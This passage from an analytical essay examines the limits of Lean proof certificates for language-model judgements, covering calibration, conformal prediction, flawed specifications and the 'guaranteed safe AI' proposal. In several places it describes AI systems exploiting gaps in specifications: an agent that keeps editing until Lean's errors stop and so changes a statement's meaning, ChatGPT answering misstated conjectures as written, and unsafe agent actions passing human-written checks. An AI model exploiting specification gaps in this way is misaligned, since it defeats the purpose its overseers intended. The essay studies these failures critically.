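At 3 bits, two runs match with probability 2⁻³, or 1/8, so they differ with probability 87.5%. Eight equally likely outputs would give the same figure. Koomullil calls about 3 bits typical for a single token when a model samples from its unaltered probabilities, but cites no measurement.

Long answers rarely repeat exactly, even when each token is nearly certain. If two runs that have matched so far also match on the next token 99% of the time, they will produce the same 100 tokens only 37% of the time. Many of the differences will be in wording, but a lawyer may only care whether the verdict is the same. The system can make the verdict more stable by asking the model several times and taking the majority answer. If each independent run has an 87% chance of "yes", two majority votes of 11 runs each will differ only about 0.25% of the time. More runs would make disagreement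 rarer but not impossible.

Fixed decoding removes the deliberate randomness by making the model always pick its most probable next token, the setting Koomullil used in his experiments, or use a random number generator with a recorded starting value. Small rounding differences between machines can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. Koomullil reasonably counts these differences as a source of randomness too, but they come from particular hardware and software, and a company can reduce them by running the same calculation in the same order each time.

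Recording the scores in the certificate is simpler, because anyone can then recheck it without running the model again. Koomullil similarly stores the models' responses from his experiments so that others can repeat his analysis. However, the model might still give a different judgement if someone ran it again.

He contrasts sampling with Lean's deterministic kernel, but the kernel's inputs include the scores. If one score falls below the threshold in a second run of the model, claim coverage may drop sharply. Lean would accept the certificates from both runs, and neither certificate would contain evidence of the other.

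### Proving calibration without labels

Koomullil conjectures that a system with no labelled data and no access to the true probabilities cannot prove that its confidence scores are calibrated without an assumption about the population. He has not completed a rigorous proof, but he expects it to build on the theory of conformal prediction.

A much simpler argument seems enough to show that a system cannot prove from the texts and scores alone that its scores are calibrated. Suppose two worlds have the same texts and the same scores, but 87% of the pairs that score 0.87 match in the first world and none of them match in the second. A proof that used only the texts and scores would work in both worlds, even though its conclusion would be false in the second. A proof of calibration therefore needs an assumption that rules out the second world.

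The argument does not apply when the answer follows from definitions. If a program reports "8,051 is composite" with 100% confidence and supplies the factors, we can check the answer by multiplying them, without labelled examples. Koomullil's condition about the true probabilities excludes this case. Definitions alone do not settle whether a datasheet discloses an invention, so somebody has to provide labels.

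Even labels cannot prove that a score is exactly calibrated. Suppose experts examine 1,000 independent pairs that scored 0.87 and find 870 matches. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the true frequency of matches is between 82.7% and 91.3%, so the score may be perfectly calibrated or a few points off. Labels can provide much clearer evidence against calibration. If the experts found only 610 matches, the interval would be 56.7% to 65.3%, well below 87%.

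### Scores that can take any value

Both calculations assume that the experts can find 1,000 pairs with the same score. If a score can be any number between 0 and 1, they may never see the same score twice. Each score then comes with a single label, match or no match, which is very weak evidence of how often pairs with that score match.

In 2020, Chirag Gupta, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proved a limit on "distribution-free" guarantees for yes-or-no questions. These guarantees hold whatever the population looks like, provided that the cases are independent draws from it. Even with unlimited data, such a guarantee of calibration is possible only if the score takes a countable number of values, meaning that they could be put in a possibly infinite list. The numbers between 0 and 1 cannot all be listed this way. The result rules out a distribution-free guarantee for Platt scaling,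 a common method that adjusts scores with a smooth curve, though the method may still work well in practice if the curve fits.

Koomullil rounds his scores to 10,001 values, so they technically meet the condition. But with 1,000 labelled cases, at least 90% of those values would have no cases. A usable guarantee needs scores grouped into much wider bins.

Suppose a company divides the scores into ten bins before looking at the labels, and each bin contains 100 labelled cases. Hoeffding's inequality then gives each bin's frequency of matches to within 17 percentage points, with 95% confidence for all ten bins together. If 61 of the 100 cases in the bin containing 0.87 are matches, that bin's true frequency is between about 44% and 78%. With 1,000 cases in each bin, the margin is 5.5 points.

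This guarantee is also weaker because it concerns only the average over a bin. Scores of 0.81 and 0.89 may get the same estimate, although pairs with the higher score match more often. Narrower bins would separate the two scores but leave fewer labelled cases in each bin.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each input

Conformal prediction guarantees an average coverage rate over many cases, but a lawyer usually has one datasheet and one claim and wants a guarantee about that case. If 90% of cases are electronics patents and 10% are chemistry patents, the prediction sets could contain the right answer for 95% of the electronics cases and only 45% of the chemistry cases, and the overall rate would still be 90%.

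Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that a method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input, whatever the population, only by returning nearly useless prediction sets. Their theorems apply to continuous inputs, where each exact input has probability zero.

Suppose a particular passage turns up once in a million cases, and the company has 99 calibration cases. The chance that any of them contains this passage is about 0.01%, so the company almost certainly can't learn the right answer for it from the calibration data. The passage may support the claim, contradict it, or do neither, and the guarantee has to hold whichever is true. If "supports" is the right answer, the set must include "supports" at least 90% of the time. The calibration data would almost always look the same if another answer were right, so the set must include "supports" about 90%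 of the time then too. The same applies to the other two answers.

The sets for this passage must therefore contain about 2.7 of the three answers on average, which is no better than conformal prediction with a model that produces its probabilities at random. When the answer can be any number, such as a price, the average width of the set must be infinite.

Texts are discrete, so a passage that appears often enough, perhaps a standard warranty paragraph, can have its own calibration cases. Most passages in a datasheet are so unlikely to repeat exactly that the theorem still describes the situation well.

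A closely related limit applies to the probability that a particular pair matches. Suppose experts label 1,000 different pairs and find 610 matches. Perhaps every pair had a 61% chance of matching, or perhaps 61% of pairs definitely match and the rest definitely don't, which seems more natural when the question is what a document discloses. No pair appears twice, so we can't tell from the labels which is true, and an interval for one pair's chance of matching would have to allow for both. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites several proofs of similar limits for conditional means and medians. For a yes-or-no question, the conditional mean is the probability of "yes" for a given input.

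### What remains possible

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, looked for guarantees stronger than an average over all cases but weaker than a promise for each case. The easiest compromise is to choose groups in advance. A company can calibrate electronics and chemistry patents separately and guarantee an average of 90% for each group. It needs at least nine calibration cases in every group, and preferably many more. The method can still do badly on a subgroup of chemistry patents without violating the guarantee.

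A method can also protect groups that nobody has named. If it covers at least 99% of all cases, it covers at least 90% of any group that makes up at least 10% of the population, because even if every miss falls in that group, the misses are at most 10% of it. The drawback is that the prediction sets have to be large enough for 99% coverage overall. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do much better when it has to protect every group above a given size. To guarantee 90% coverage in groups as small as 1% of the population, this approach requires 99.9% coverage overall and at least 999 calibration cases.

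Another possible target is how misses are spread across inputs. A method that misses 10% of the time on every input has the same average miss rate as one that always misses on a tenth of inputs and never on the rest. But the average of the *squared* miss rate is 0.01 for the first and 0.10 for the second, so limiting that average would penalise concentrated failures. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* aims for this kind of control, using a general power k instead of the square.

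A company may also draw an unlucky calibration set. An average guarantee of 90% permits a method that is always right for nine companies in ten and always wrong for the tenth. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes this worst case and shows that some distribution-free methods can rule it out. With these methods, there is a high probability that a company will draw data that gives it a coverage rate close to the target. The method with 99 calibration cases in the previous section has this property if the cases are independent.

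Stronger statements about individual inputs require assumptions about the population. For example, Zhang and Candès assumed in 2024 that the nonconformity scores follow a mixture of distributions, and obtained approximate coverage for both the individual input and the particular data set. Another common assumption is that similar inputs have similar chances of each answer, so cases near the new one can be used in place of exact repeats. This may be reasonable for sensor readings that change gradually, but it is riskier for patent claims, where inserting "not" can reverse the right answer while barely changing the embedding.

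## Does the proved statement mean what its reader takes it to mean?

In 2025 a public repository of Lean code, now called LeanVerifier, offered a framework for proving that machine-learning models were fair and robust. According to a reader who examined the code, its fairness theorem covered a classifier that accepts everybody. "Fair" meant accepting the same share of people in every demographic group. A classifier that accepts everybody accepts 100% of each group, so the theorem is true. But it doesn't show whether a bank's software treats loan applicants fairly, because that software rejects some of them.

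A more useful theorem would have to be about actual people. It could list 10,000 past applicants, with a proof by counting that the classifier accepted 40% of the men and 40% of the women. That theorem would not cover future applicants. It would also hold for a bank that accepted the most creditworthy 40% of the men and a random 40% of the women, which few people would call fair. The kernel checks the proof of the specification, the formal statement that somebody chose to write down, but not whether that statement answers the reader's question.

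In *Lean Verifier ie Formal verification of ML Models* (Robert, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a thread about the same repository on Lean's discussion forum, Alex Meiburg found that the repository's definition of robustness required any two inputs less than ε apart to get the same answer. This forces the classifier to give every input the same answer. If ε is 0.1, the inputs 0 and 0.09 must get the same answer, and so must 0.09 and 0.18. Twelve steps of at most 0.09 connect 0 to 1, so those two inputs must get the same answer as well.

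The repository nevertheless contained a proof that a model was robust. The proof was valid, but it assumed as axioms that the model's score changes continuously with the input and is always at least 0.1 or at most −0.1. A continuous score cannot get from −0.1 to 0.1 without passing through the values in between, so any model that satisfies both axioms gives every input the same answer and is useless as a classifier.

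By July 2026 LeanVerifier had withdrawn this material and supported only one claim, which is much smaller than what the repository began with but means what it appears to mean. It concerns classifiers that multiply each input by a weight, add the results to a constant, and answer "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose the score is 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.4. Changing each input by at most ε changes the score by at most 2ε + 3ε, or 5ε. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.2 the score is 1.0, so if neither input changes by more than 0.1, the score is still at least 0.5 and the answer is still "yes".

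### Mistakes in the list of elements

In Koomullil's patent system, the specification depends on how a language model splits the claim into elements. The earlier example had three elements (a circuit board, memory devices and a number of ranks) and claim coverage of 84.2%. Suppose the claim also requires the module to translate memory commands, which the product doesn't do. If that element scored 0.10 with a weight of 3.0, claim coverage would be 48.9%. If the language model leaves the element out, the certificate still gives 84.2%, and every proof in it is valid.

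Omitting an element of the claim can cause a false alarm, but a company can also gain false confidence if the model invents one. If the model turns "mounted on a circuit board" into "soldered to a circuit board", a product whose memory sits in sockets may score below the threshold. The freedom-to-operate procedure would then return "clear", with a proof, for a product that contains every element of the real claim.

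The model can also find the right elements and label them wrongly. Suppose the ranks element scores 0.58. Correctly labelled as a quantitative limit, it has a weight of 2.0, and claim coverage is 69.7%, just under Koomullil's cut-off of 70%. If the model labels it structural instead, its weight falls to 1.0, claim coverage rises to 74.8%, and the system counts the claim as satisfied.

A missing dependency can matter even more. When the memory devices scored 0.64, the ranks element dropped to zero and claim coverage was 27.6%. If the model omits the ranks' dependency on the memory devices, coverage is 77.3%. The proof that the graph has no loops still holds, because removing a dependency cannot create a loop.

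Even with a perfect list, the score may not measure what its name suggests. Koomullil labels each text as claim language, a description of an implementation, or evidence about a product, but the similarity function compares only the words. A datasheet sentence about a competitor's module can therefore score as high as one about the product itself.

For answers written by a language model, Koomullil guards against omissions by checking that the extracted claims recombine into the answer. A program converts the recombined claims and the answer to a standard form and compares them. If that form ignores only capitalization and punctuation, even accurate decompositions will usually fail, because models rarely reuse the exact wording. But if it discards too many words, it may drop a "not" and let through a claim that contradicts the answer.

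The check doesn't cover the weights either. In the invented medical answer from earlier, if the contradicted allergy claim had a weight of 0.3 instead of 1.5, it would make up 4.4% of the total, which is below the 5% limit. The claims would still recombine perfectly, and the system would release the answer.

### Four tiers of assumption

Koomullil ranks his four tiers of assumption by how far he thinks an auditor can trust them:

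| Tier | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own axioms | Two propositions that imply each other are equal | That the list contains only the three usual axioms |
| Mathematics not yet in Lean's library in the required form | Hoeffding's inequality | The exact wording, and whether a Lean proof now exists |
| Cryptography | Nobody can find two files with the same hash | Which hash function the supplier uses, and known attacks on it |
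| Judgements of models or people | A model correctly classifies whether a passage supports a claim | Test results from the field in which the customer will use it |

The order makes sense only if each assumption is written correctly. Koomullil's faulty rule for subtracting embeddings, for example, belongs to the second tier. A false mathematical axiom can do more damage than a false judgement, because it may contradict something Lean can prove, and Lean could then prove any statement. Lean usually has no definition of "supports" that could refute a claim about a language model, so a false assumption of that kind undermines only the conclusions that use it.

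The third tier has a similar problem. There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash, and an axiom saying that no two files share one would contradict this. Cryptographers instead assume that nobody can find such a pair with a realistic amount of computing, which is considerably harder to write in Lean.

### What to ask about the five oracle assumptions

Koomullil lists the evidence that a supplier should keep for each of the five oracle assumptions in the fourth tier. The last column of the table adds a question that this evidence could leave open:

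| Assumption | Evidence Koomullil asks for | Further question |
|---|---|---|
| The listed rewordings keep the meaning, and the other listed edits change it | Labels for the texts, with figures for agreement | Who chose the rewordings? |
| A model correctly judges whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim | Results on separate test cases from the same field, compared with experts' labels | How often does it find support where there is none? |
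| The extracted claims add up to the original answer | How often separate test answers pass the recombination check | Do human readers notice missing qualifications? |
| The stated confidence in a reasoning step is no higher than its chance of being right | Tests on separate chains of reasoning, compared with human grades | Were the test problems as hard as the real ones? |
| Repeated samples from a model are independent and come from the same distribution | A commitment to the sampling procedure, and logs showing that nothing carries over between samples | Did the supplier discard any samples? |

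He wants suppliers to check the sampling assumption on every call and repeat the tests for rewordings every quarter. He also wants them to repeat both those tests and the monthly tests for support whenever the model behind them changes.

The second assumption covers *every* pair of claim and passage, but a test can only estimate how often the model is right. Suppose the model wrongly reports support for 1% of passages that don't support a claim. Koomullil's example of a realistic workload includes 100 passages, and his system keeps the highest support that any of them gives. If the errors are independent, an unsupported claim has a 63% chance of at least one false report of support. A supplier could truthfully advertise the model as 99% accurate even though the system mislabels most unsupported claims. An auditor should therefore ask for the error rate per claim, with the usual number of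 passages, instead of the rate per pair.

The fourth assumption looks especially doubtful if the confidence comes from the model itself. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average stated chance of success was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. The estimates were still useful for ranking, since a conjecture it resolved had a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71% of the time. The study tested whole problems, not single steps, but the results are a good reason to insist on outside tests.

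### Does naming an assumption reduce the risk?

The robustness proof on the Lean forum supports the case for naming assumptions. Its author had written down the two axioms, so Meiburg could work out that they allowed only a constant classifier. If the author had hidden the same assumptions in a confidence score, no outside reader could have found them. Koomullil also says that a certificate without test results for its oracle assumptions is not auditable, even if it passes the kernel.

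Software can confirm only that an assumption appears on an approved list, not that the tests behind it exist or had good results. Once the assumption about a language model's judgement is on that list, an automated audit treats it just like an axiom that mathematicians have used for a century. A busy customer may see only that the certificate passed.

An "axiom-free" certificate can pass an audit and still mislead its reader. In Koomullil's certificate for AI agents, Lean checks stated conditions before and after each action, such as deleting a file, and the proofs use no axioms. In his test on a simulated file system, this method blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he injected, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no legitimate deletions, but it fell well short of his 95% target. The other third of the unsafe actions got through because the human-written conditions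 didn't rule them out.

Koomullil treats this failure as useful because he could tell from the log of missed actions which conditions to extend. That is reasonable for an experiment where he already knew which actions were unsafe. In ordinary use, nobody labels the unsafe actions, and one that satisfies the written conditions looks the same in the log as a safe action. Naming the assumptions helps a careful recipient reduce the risk, but it probably increases the risk for a recipient who reads no further than "verified".

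### Certificates in US courts

US courts have not tested certificates of this kind. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that were applied reliably. In 2025 a federal rules committee proposed similar requirements for machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert.

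A Lean proof would show only that the expert had applied the formula to the scores correctly. The other side could accept the arithmetic and still ask how often an element with a score of 0.87 is actually present. Nobody has measured that for Koomullil's system.

The judge also decides what the terms of a patent claim mean. If the judge adopts the narrow reading of "first number of ranks", a certificate based on the broad reading concerns a claim that is no longer in dispute. Koomullil scores both readings, which helps. But "formally verified" sounds impressive, and a jury might think it applies to the infringement instead of the percentage.

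### Translating ordinary language into Lean

Specifications should be easiest to get right in mathematics, because its statements are already precise. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean, without proving them. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it as well formed and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored it at least 9 out of 10.

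An agent built on GPT-5.2 wrote well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the full test. Three human reviewers examined all 67 translations that were well formed but failed, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong.

One of the statements was that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The agent's translation looks right, but Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies both conditions but does not contain the identity. The human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so expert reading is not completely reliable either.

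Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed translations by 49 percentage points on average, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the test of meaning. An agent that keeps editing until the errors stop can easily change what the original statement meant.

Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote well-formed Lean for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements for each model. Two other AI systems, one of them also based on Opus 5.5, reviewed the 54 rejected translations and classified only 4 as real errors. In tests against human labels, this kind of review missed about one error in six, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The results still suggest that the judge has become a bigger problem than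 the translators.

In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the company Succinct, Claude made errors in the statements to prove but took no shortcuts in the proofs. It often swapped "for every" and "there exists". In a patent certificate, that would turn "for every element, there is a passage that discloses it" into "there is a passage that discloses every element". Succinct recommends that people write the statements by hand and use the model only for the proofs.

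People make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in formally verified encryption code from the company Cryspen, two of them in the mathematical specification. Cryspen had written that nobody had found a bug in its verified code, and the two companies are in an open dispute.

### Using Lean to check a judge

In ten cases, GPT-5.2 accepted a translation by one of the two newer models and rejected what looked like the same translation by the other. Zhang and colleagues used Lean to find out whether the statements differed. Claude agents wrote proofs that each statement in a pair implies the other. A fixed program inserted the original statements, so the agents could not alter them, and then checked the proofs and their axioms.

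Lean proved nine of the ten pairs equivalent. The two statements in one pair were identical, character for character, but GPT-5.2 had given them 10 and 2. The tenth pair differed in one of its hypotheses, and the agents did not prove it equivalent.

Lean also refuted four of the nine mistaken reasons that the reviewing models had identified. For example, GPT-5.2 had rejected one translation on the grounds that a product of two swaps was the inverse of the intended permutation. Lean computed the product and confirmed that it was the intended permutation itself.

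A kernel can therefore show that a judge was inconsistent, without anyone relying on another judge. It cannot show which of the two grades was right, since two equivalent translations may both be wrong. Equivalence can also be too weak a test. Any two true statements imply each other, so a theorem about matrices is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. To guard against this, the program requires the proof in each direction to use the statement it assumes. The nine proofs also work by unfolding definitions or directly matching hypotheses and conclusions.

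A scoring pipeline could use the same method. If two models independently split a patent claim into elements, Lean could compare the two graphs, and any difference would be a reason for a lawyer to check the claim again. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because different models often make the same mistakes.

### Answers to the question as written

Khaitan and colleagues provide Lean certificates for 13 of the conjectures, including all nine successes, and are unusually clear about the certificates' limits. Lean's library lacks much of the geometry involved, so for some of the harder results they wrote the missing facts into the theorem as hypotheses and proved the rest in Lean. The axiom audit doesn't list these hypotheses.

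They also checked the wording by having one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the result with the original. In an early draft, this check caught a missing change of scale that would have left one theorem with a hypothesis nothing could satisfy. All 13 statements passed in their final versions.

Two of the 13 still answered the wrong question. One conjecture, as written, allowed a constant to be zero, in which case its main equation imposed no real condition. The other conjecture, as written, left out a technical requirement. ChatGPT found counterexamples that used these gaps. Its answers were correct for the questions as written, but Khaitan and colleagues didn't count them as successes. Comparing the Lean statements with the written questions could not have revealed the mistakes, because they were already in the written questions.

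The paper describes four certificates, including these two, as its strongest evidence because they don't depend on any unproved geometry. They are strong evidence for the formal statements but provide almost no evidence for the conjectures that mathematicians cared about.

### A false formula that passed 32,256 checks

The certificates in *WitCert* (Wei, Liu et al., 2026) concern a quantity a computer can measure exactly. Language models store numbers for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and companies compress these numbers to save memory. Compression changes the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token counts. *WitCert* calculates an upper limit on this change while the model runs.

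Wei and colleagues' first formula for the maximum change in attention weights was wrong. It used a limit on the size of each token's compression error, and gave a very small result whenever those limits were equal. Suppose two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.5 and an error of at most 0.1. If the errors are +0.1 and −0.1, the weights become about 0.55 and 0.45, each changing by 0.0498. The formula gave a maximum change of 0.0064, nearly eight times too small.

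It had nevertheless passed 32,256 checks, because each check compared the average change over a batch with the average limit. Checking individual cases exposed the fault immediately. For the new formula, let c be the error limit for each token and A the average of eᶜ, weighted by attention. Then

change in attention ≤ ½(A² − 1),

which gives 0.11 in the example. Wei and colleagues prove this and tested it on 500,000 cases designed to break it. Here formal proof has a clear advantage over testing, since a sound kernel would have rejected any proof of the first formula.

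Even a correct theorem applies to a program only if its assumptions hold in the running code. One of WitCert's theorems assumes that rounding moves each number by at most half a step. Wei and colleagues found that calculating with a 32-bit step size but storing a 16-bit one broke this assumption 1,639 times, so the theorem no longer applied to the program.

Customers also care more about answers than attention weights. WitCert's limit on the change in attention is a useful warning signal, but it does not limit how many answers are wrong. One compression method had almost no steps on which WitCert could certify a small change, yet it scored 73.7 on a set of hard retrieval tasks, against 79.3 without compression. The average hid some damage, as complete failures rose from 19 to 28 out of 150.

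### The dispute over proved safety

Some researchers want to use proof certificates for much larger questions. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called "guaranteed safe AI". It needs a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency based its Safeguarded AI programme on similar ideas. Its thesis was that powerful, untrusted AI systems could search for proofs while simple checkers verified them. The programme focused on computer-controlled physical systems.

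A proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. Suppose a controller fills a 100-litre tank at no more than 2 litres a minute, reads the level once a minute, and closes the valve when the level reaches 98 litres. We can prove that the tank never overflows if the valve closes at once, but a real valve may close slowly, and the tank could then overflow.

Supporters can reply that the model only has to be cautious, not exact. If the valve may take up to three minutes to close, the controller can close it at 92 litres instead, and the proof holds again. The system can also shut down if it gets a reading that is impossible under the model. This is a good reply for slow valves and other faults that engineers have thought of. It is much weaker for a valve that never closes, since the shutdown may rely on the same valve.

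The other objection is that many things people want from AI have no formal definition. Proving that a language model never makes false statements would require a formal account of what makes any statement true. Supporters can answer that some important dangers are easier to define, such as a voltage outside a safe range, and that current AI systems usually have no precise specification. They can add that testing, too, requires someone to decide what counts as a failure.

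Testing has one advantage over proof. An expert can judge whether a datasheet discloses an invention without first defining "discloses" for every possible datasheet, whereas a proof needs that definition in advance.

The two misstated conjectures suggest a further difficulty for Dalrymple's approach. ChatGPT searched for any answer that satisfied the question as written, and twice it found one the questioners had not intended. More capable systems will be better at finding proofs, which helps the programme, but also at finding gaps in specifications. Proved safety therefore looks most promising for physical systems with a few measurable limits, where engineers can read the whole specification and test the model behind it. A specification for "do not harm people" would be far longer and have many more gaps for a capable system to find.
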